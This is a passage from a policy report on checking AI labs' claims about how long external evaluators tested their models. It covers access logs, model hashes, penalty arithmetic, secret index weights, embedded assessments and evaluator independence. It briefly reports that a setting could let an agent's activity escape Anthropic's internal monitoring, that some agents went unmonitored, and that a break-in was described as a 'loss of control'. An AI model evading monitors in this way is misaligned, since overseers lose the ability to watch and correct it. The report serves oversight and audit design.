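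| Escapes | medium; hard to hide once public, but easy to reclassify | months after release | users, outside researchers and the lab |
| Capture-recapture estimate | medium; the lab can choose similar teams | before release | whoever can compare the teams' findings |
| Evaluator's statement | medium; the lab needs the evaluator's cooperation | at release | the evaluator |
| Evaluator hours | medium; someone has to pay for them | at release | the evaluator |
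| Share of test plan completed | low, unless someone else judges the plan | at release | the evaluator |
| Runs and computing use | low | at release | the evaluator and the lab |
| Nominal duration | very low | at release | the lab and the evaluator |

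## Who could verify these measures, and at what cost?

The lab holds most of the records behind these measures and benefits when the figures look good. Evaluators hold many of the rest but may need the lab's permission to publish them. Outsiders can trust the figures more if two parties keep separate records, or if someone independent has the right to inspect the records.

### Two records of the same days

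The easiest check is for evaluators to publish their own record of when they ran their first query, which version they had on each day, and when their access ended. A lab would then need the evaluator's cooperation to overstate its testing window.

Contracts can prevent evaluators from disclosing how long they had to test a model. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, confidential information includes the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator may need consent even to reveal how many days OpenAI had promised it. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, but by then few people will still be deciding whether to use the model. One sentence in the contract could let evaluators publish the dates of their work without review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar arrangement,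 in which a developer may block publication of an evaluator's findings but the purpose and dates of the work still become public.

An access log is more detailed, because the lab's servers can record the time of each query, the account that sent it, the model version that answered and the number of tokens. This shows that someone used a given version on a given day. It doesn't show that anyone read the answers, just as payroll records in nursing homes show hours worked but not the quality of care. A script that sends one question every morning could also make an idle week look busy, so the log has to show the amount of use as well as the dates.

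A lab could edit its own log, but the evaluator's test software can keep a second one, and the two should match query by query. Some evaluators don't want the lab to log their tests at all, because the prompts could help it train a model to pass them. OpenAI gives some assessors "zero-data retention", which means it doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. A lab can do this and still keep a log for checking testing time, because that requires only times, model versions and token counts.

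### A fingerprint for the tested version

Logs are less useful if the version names in them are unreliable. A cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, can help. The same file always gives the same string, even a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

A lab could publish the hash of its release candidate on the day the evaluator gets access, and the hash of the launched model on launch day. If the two hashes match, the files are identical. This reveals no secrets, because nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. Publication also proves that this version existed by that date, so the lab can't later backdate the release candidate by two weeks.

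However, an evaluator usually queries a model over the internet and doesn't have its files. It can't calculate the hash itself, so it has to trust that the model it is querying is the one with the published hash. An inspector inside the lab could watch staff calculate the hash and load the model. An outside evaluator can only compare behaviour, for example by repeating a secret set of tasks after launch.

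If two hashes don't match, they don't show how much the model has changed. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run produces a new hash, and so does another month of training. A match can also mislead, because many safeguards are separate from the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A lab could replace a filter on launch day without changing the hash of the weights. It would therefore be better to hash each part of the system separately.

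| Part | Possible late change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | further training or compression | a sample of all tests |
| System prompt | new instructions about what to refuse | refusals and jailbreaks |
| Filters on questions and answers | new rules after a successful jailbreak | jailbreaks |
| Tools, effort settings and token limits | a higher effort setting | long tasks, such as simulated cyberattacks |

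AISI couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards because the version it tested had a configuration fault. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of the intended configuration and calculated another from the servers AISI was using, someone might have noticed the fault before testing began. Safeguards also keep changing after launch, so the lab would need to publish a new fingerprint each time they change.

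### How large would a penalty have to be?

Records deter padding only if someone checks them and a lab loses something when caught padding. In the earlier calculation, Lab A received a reward of 2 for each reported day. Ten padded days added 20 to its payoff and arranging them subtracted 10, for a net gain of 10. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the lab loses a tenth of the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed 100 to make padding unprofitable. That is severe compared with Lab A's entire payoff, including its own benefit from testing, which is about 52 with the padding and 42 without it.

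If detection also cancels the reward for the padded days, the penalty can be a little smaller. The lab then expects to keep 0.9 × 20 = 18 and still pays 10, which leaves a gain of 8, so the penalty must exceed 80.

Both results assume that the chance of detection doesn't depend on the amount of padding. Suppose instead that each padded day adds one percentage point to it. Ten days still carry a one-in-ten risk, but the lab can now reduce its risk by padding less. With a penalty F, and with the reward left in place, it pads until 2 − 0.2g = F/100, which gives

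g = 10 − F/20

A penalty of 100 now reduces the padding from ten days to five. Eliminating it takes a penalty of 200.

Raising the chance of detection may be easier than raising the penalty. If the chance is one in two and doesn't depend on the amount of padding, a penalty just above 20 is enough, and if detection is certain, just above 10. Inspectors with few staff often check cases at random, so everyone has to keep good records in case they are picked. But with only about four major releases a year, checking one in ten would mean one check every two and a half years, so an auditor might as well check them all.

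Surprise visits to a lab are harder to arrange than checks of records. Inspectors visit nuclear sites and drug factories unannounced, but Charnock and colleagues point out that an AI lab may need time to vet visitors and prepare devices for them, and might even have to pause a large training run. They expect surprise to add little when the evidence is hard to manipulate in advance. Testing dates would be hard to manipulate if the evaluator kept its own log of them.

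A large penalty also does more harm to honest labs when the checks are wrong. If the checks wrongly flag an honest lab in 2% of its releases, and the penalty is 100, the lab loses an average of 2 per release, which equals the reward for one day of testing. Labs can also have innocent reasons for idle days, so it would be fairer to penalise false or misleading figures than idleness.

### Who could impose one?

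An evaluator that depends on a lab for access can hardly punish it. The Future of Life Institute could lower a company's grade, but testing time has little influence on its grades, and the company can stop answering its survey. Governments could do more, although the laws passed so far give auditors little to check about testing time.

Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to requiring an audit of the time external evaluators get. According to Charnock and colleagues, the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with the section that includes this requirement. If a developer promised evaluators 20 business days with the release candidate in its framework, the auditor could presumably ask for the dates. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind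 promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them when they are "available and feasible". A lab could keep these promises without giving evaluators a set number of days.

California's AB 1405 was introduced in 2025. That year's version of the bill would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. This could help a reader judge an auditor, but it wouldn't entitle the auditor to a lab's access logs.

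California also sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit isn't about reported testing time, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which might include testing dates.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion, which is probably far more than it could gain by padding its testing time. Signatories of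 the Code of Practice must also tell the AI Office what access and resources they gave evaluators, so officials could compare a reported testing window with the lab's records.

It would be hard to show that the lab had broken a rule. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time, and a lab that reported true dates may have complied fully even if some of the days between them were idle. There seems to be no public enforcement case about testing time so far.

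### Keeping the weights secret

The publisher of an index can't fine labs, but it can make gaming less attractive by not telling them how much each measure counts. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses this approach for a worker who has two tasks and knows better than the employer which is easier. A worker who knows how the employer will weight the tasks can concentrate on whichever pays best for the effort. If the weights are uncertain, a worker who dislikes risk will spread the effort more evenly.

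Suppose a lab can put ten units of effort into longer or deeper testing, and each unit adds one point to the measure it goes toward. If the announced weights are 60% for length and 40% for depth, the lab scores 6 by putting everything into length and 4 by putting everything into depth, so it chooses length. Suppose instead the lab is told only that one measure will count for 80% and the other for 20%, and each is equally likely to get the larger weight. Putting everything into length then scores either 8 or 2, while an even split always scores 5. Both options average 5, so a lab that dislikes risk will prefer the even split.

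Ederer, Holden and Meyer find that secrecy is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer needs both tasks done and the worker strongly dislikes risk and only weakly prefers one task to the other. The last condition may not hold here, because a lab may find padding far easier than real testing. If adding an idle day takes almost no effort, a lab will add it even if it isn't sure the day will count. An index would do better to announce a weight of zero for nominal duration. Secret weights make more sense for measures that all take real work, such as evaluator hours and planted faults found.

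Keeping the weights secret also has drawbacks. Readers can't check how a company got its grade, companies don't know what to improve, and an index could change the weights afterwards to favour someone. To prevent that last abuse, the index can write its weights in a file before companies answer, add a long random string so that nobody can find the weights by guessing, and publish the file's hash. It then publishes the file itself with the grades, and anyone can use the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. But companies then know the old weights, so the index needs new ones for its next edition, and grades from different years become hard to compare.

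### Evaluators inside the lab

Evaluators can work inside a lab instead of checking its records from outside. In an embedded assessment, they get about the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs start hosting these assessments now, and distinguish three ways to set how long an assessment lasts.

A fixed assessment ends on an agreed date, which makes staffing easy to plan, but it may end before the evaluators have followed up on their findings. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research initially had two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI then agreed to two more visits, which brought the total to six days.

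A flexible assessment continues until the evaluators have met set criteria, such as completing certain tests or reaching an agreed level of confidence. A lab that wanted to finish soon would gain nothing from idle days, which would only delay the end. However, the lab and the evaluators may disagree about whether the work is finished, and a maximum length could give the lab a reason to wait for the time to run out.

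In a continuous assessment, evaluators stay at the lab indefinitely, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. There is no separate testing window, so nobody can choose a convenient start or end date, but this arrangement requires the most staff. Charnock and colleagues prefer it, with detailed public reports at least every three months, because labs change their internal systems so often.

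Even a short embedded assessment can reveal things that outside testing would miss. In METR's 2026 pilot at Anthropic, one person spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing a single software setting could let an agent's activity escape monitoring, a flaw METR considered very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR also found a fault that had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

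In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-like access too. The table shows the pilots and two of the arrangements that followed.

| Evaluator and lab | Date | People and time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | March 2026 | one person, three weeks | part of the internal monitoring system |
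| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | July and August 2026 | three people, six days on site | no queries to the model involved |
| METR at Anthropic | announced 15 October 2026 | six people, ongoing access promised | no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | announced 16 November 2026 | six people, four months | OpenAI may withhold some information and chooses which staff they can speak to |

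Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which currently includes SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact some information. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

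METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected important evidence. Testing dates would hardly help a competitor, so a lab would have trouble justifying their removal for the same reason.

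In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced its programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. According to ITPro, assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment teams, and that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

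NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme doesn't give evaluators employee-level access, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them.

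Reporting four months inside a lab can overstate how much testing was done, just as reporting four weeks of remote access can. Six people could do up to 24 person-months of work in four months, but much less if they spend the first month waiting for accounts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. This safeguard should allow Apollo to tell the public if it loses a month to delays.

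### How much an auditor takes on trust

Embedded evaluators may still depend on the lab for some of their information. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They regard the lowest, AAL-1, as the best of current practice and recommend it for advanced AI in general. At that level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal they set for the leading companies, auditors get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation.

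AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to assume even less, but neither level is technically or organisationally possible yet. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

An AAL-1 audit of testing time might compare a lab's reported dates with documents the lab supplied. An AAL-2 audit could also check access logs and interview the engineers who supported the evaluators. Neither could rule out that a lab had forged all its records, but labs rarely need to forge records to pad testing time. An AAL-2 auditor would probably notice if an evaluator had been idle for two weeks.

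Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, for example when a lab replaces its safeguards after the audit.

### Delay, security and scarce evaluators

Companies have reasons to resist some of this besides wanting to hide their testing. Two submissions on drafts of the EU Code, filed in the German parliament's lobby register, argue for more flexibility. Neither names its author, so readers can't tell which companies backed them.

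*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* opposes a duty to give external evaluators sufficient time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access, arguing that the duty went far beyond existing practice. It recommends that the Code also recognise assessments after release, such as outside research and rewards for people who report faults. These can find problems that a small team would miss, but only after users have been exposed.

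The same submission makes a stronger argument about a different proposal, which would have required companies to commit a set percentage of engineering hours. It warns that requiring a fixed amount of effort favours current methods over automation. The same concern applies to testing days, which is a good reason to report completed tests and staff hours alongside them.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asks for external assessment to be optional. It would encourage assessment before release only if a model posed additional risks, the company lacked in-house expertise, and qualified assessors were available. The second condition would exempt the largest labs, which have the most expertise and build many of the most capable models. That condition also overlooks a main reason for outside testing, which is to have someone without a stake in the launch check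 the company's conclusions.

Assessors are scarce, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) also notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. Suppose a rule required three evaluators for 20 business days in each of four risk areas, for twelve releases a year. That comes to 2,880 person-days, or about 13 people working 220 days a year. If four labs launched in the same month, however, they would need 48 specialists at once. A rule that counts days could then increase padding, because labs would open access on time to organisations with no evaluators free to use it.

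The final Code partly allows for this. A signatory that searches early and still can't find a qualified external evaluator may go without one, but it must account for the added uncertainty. Staggered launches would also help, though competing labs have little reason to coordinate them. Embedded assessments could make the shortage worse at first. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to staff them by moving people from other work, including pre-release tests.

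Some checks don't delay a launch. Publishing dates and hashes takes very little time, and embedded evaluators can examine a model while the lab is still training it. A retest of the final safeguards has to wait until they are finished, but after a minor update an evaluator could repeat only the affected tests.

Security concerns are strongest for access to a model's weights, training methods and versions without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need and to show beforehand that they can protect it. Working inside the lab can be safer than remote access, since assessors can use company devices and leave sensitive material in the building, but they may also overhear secrets unrelated to their assessment. Checking only testing time avoids most of these risks, because neither a hash nor a list of query times contains the model.

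Supporting evaluators also takes engineers away from other work, possibly including safety work. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and one staff member to coordinate each assessment. This would reduce the burden, but giving outsiders useful help would still take some of the engineers' time.

### Evaluators who need the lab's goodwill

An evaluator's record is less independent if the lab decides whether to invite the evaluator back. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers, and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

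Compensation can also give assessors a reason to favor the lab. OpenAI offers it to all its assessors, as payment or free use of its models, and some decline it. The company says payment never depends on the results, which removes the most direct incentive. But an assessor may still hope for another contract, and one that declines the money still needs access to do its research.

An evaluator can also become too involved in the lab's work. ITPro reports that Goodfire will help analyse and debug models during training, and that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This may make the models safer, but Goodfire would find it hard to judge independently whether its own fixes had worked.

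Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest, keep editorial control of their reports and wait before taking a job at a lab they have assessed. Evaluators could also take turns, though each new team would need time to learn the lab's systems, and there may not be enough teams. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. For example, labs could pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose the evaluator for each release.

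Government institutes such as AISI don't need a lab's money, but they too rely largely on voluntary access. An American meat company, by contrast, can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so it has a reason to make the inspector's work easy. AI labs can usually launch a model whether or not any particular evaluator has finished testing it.
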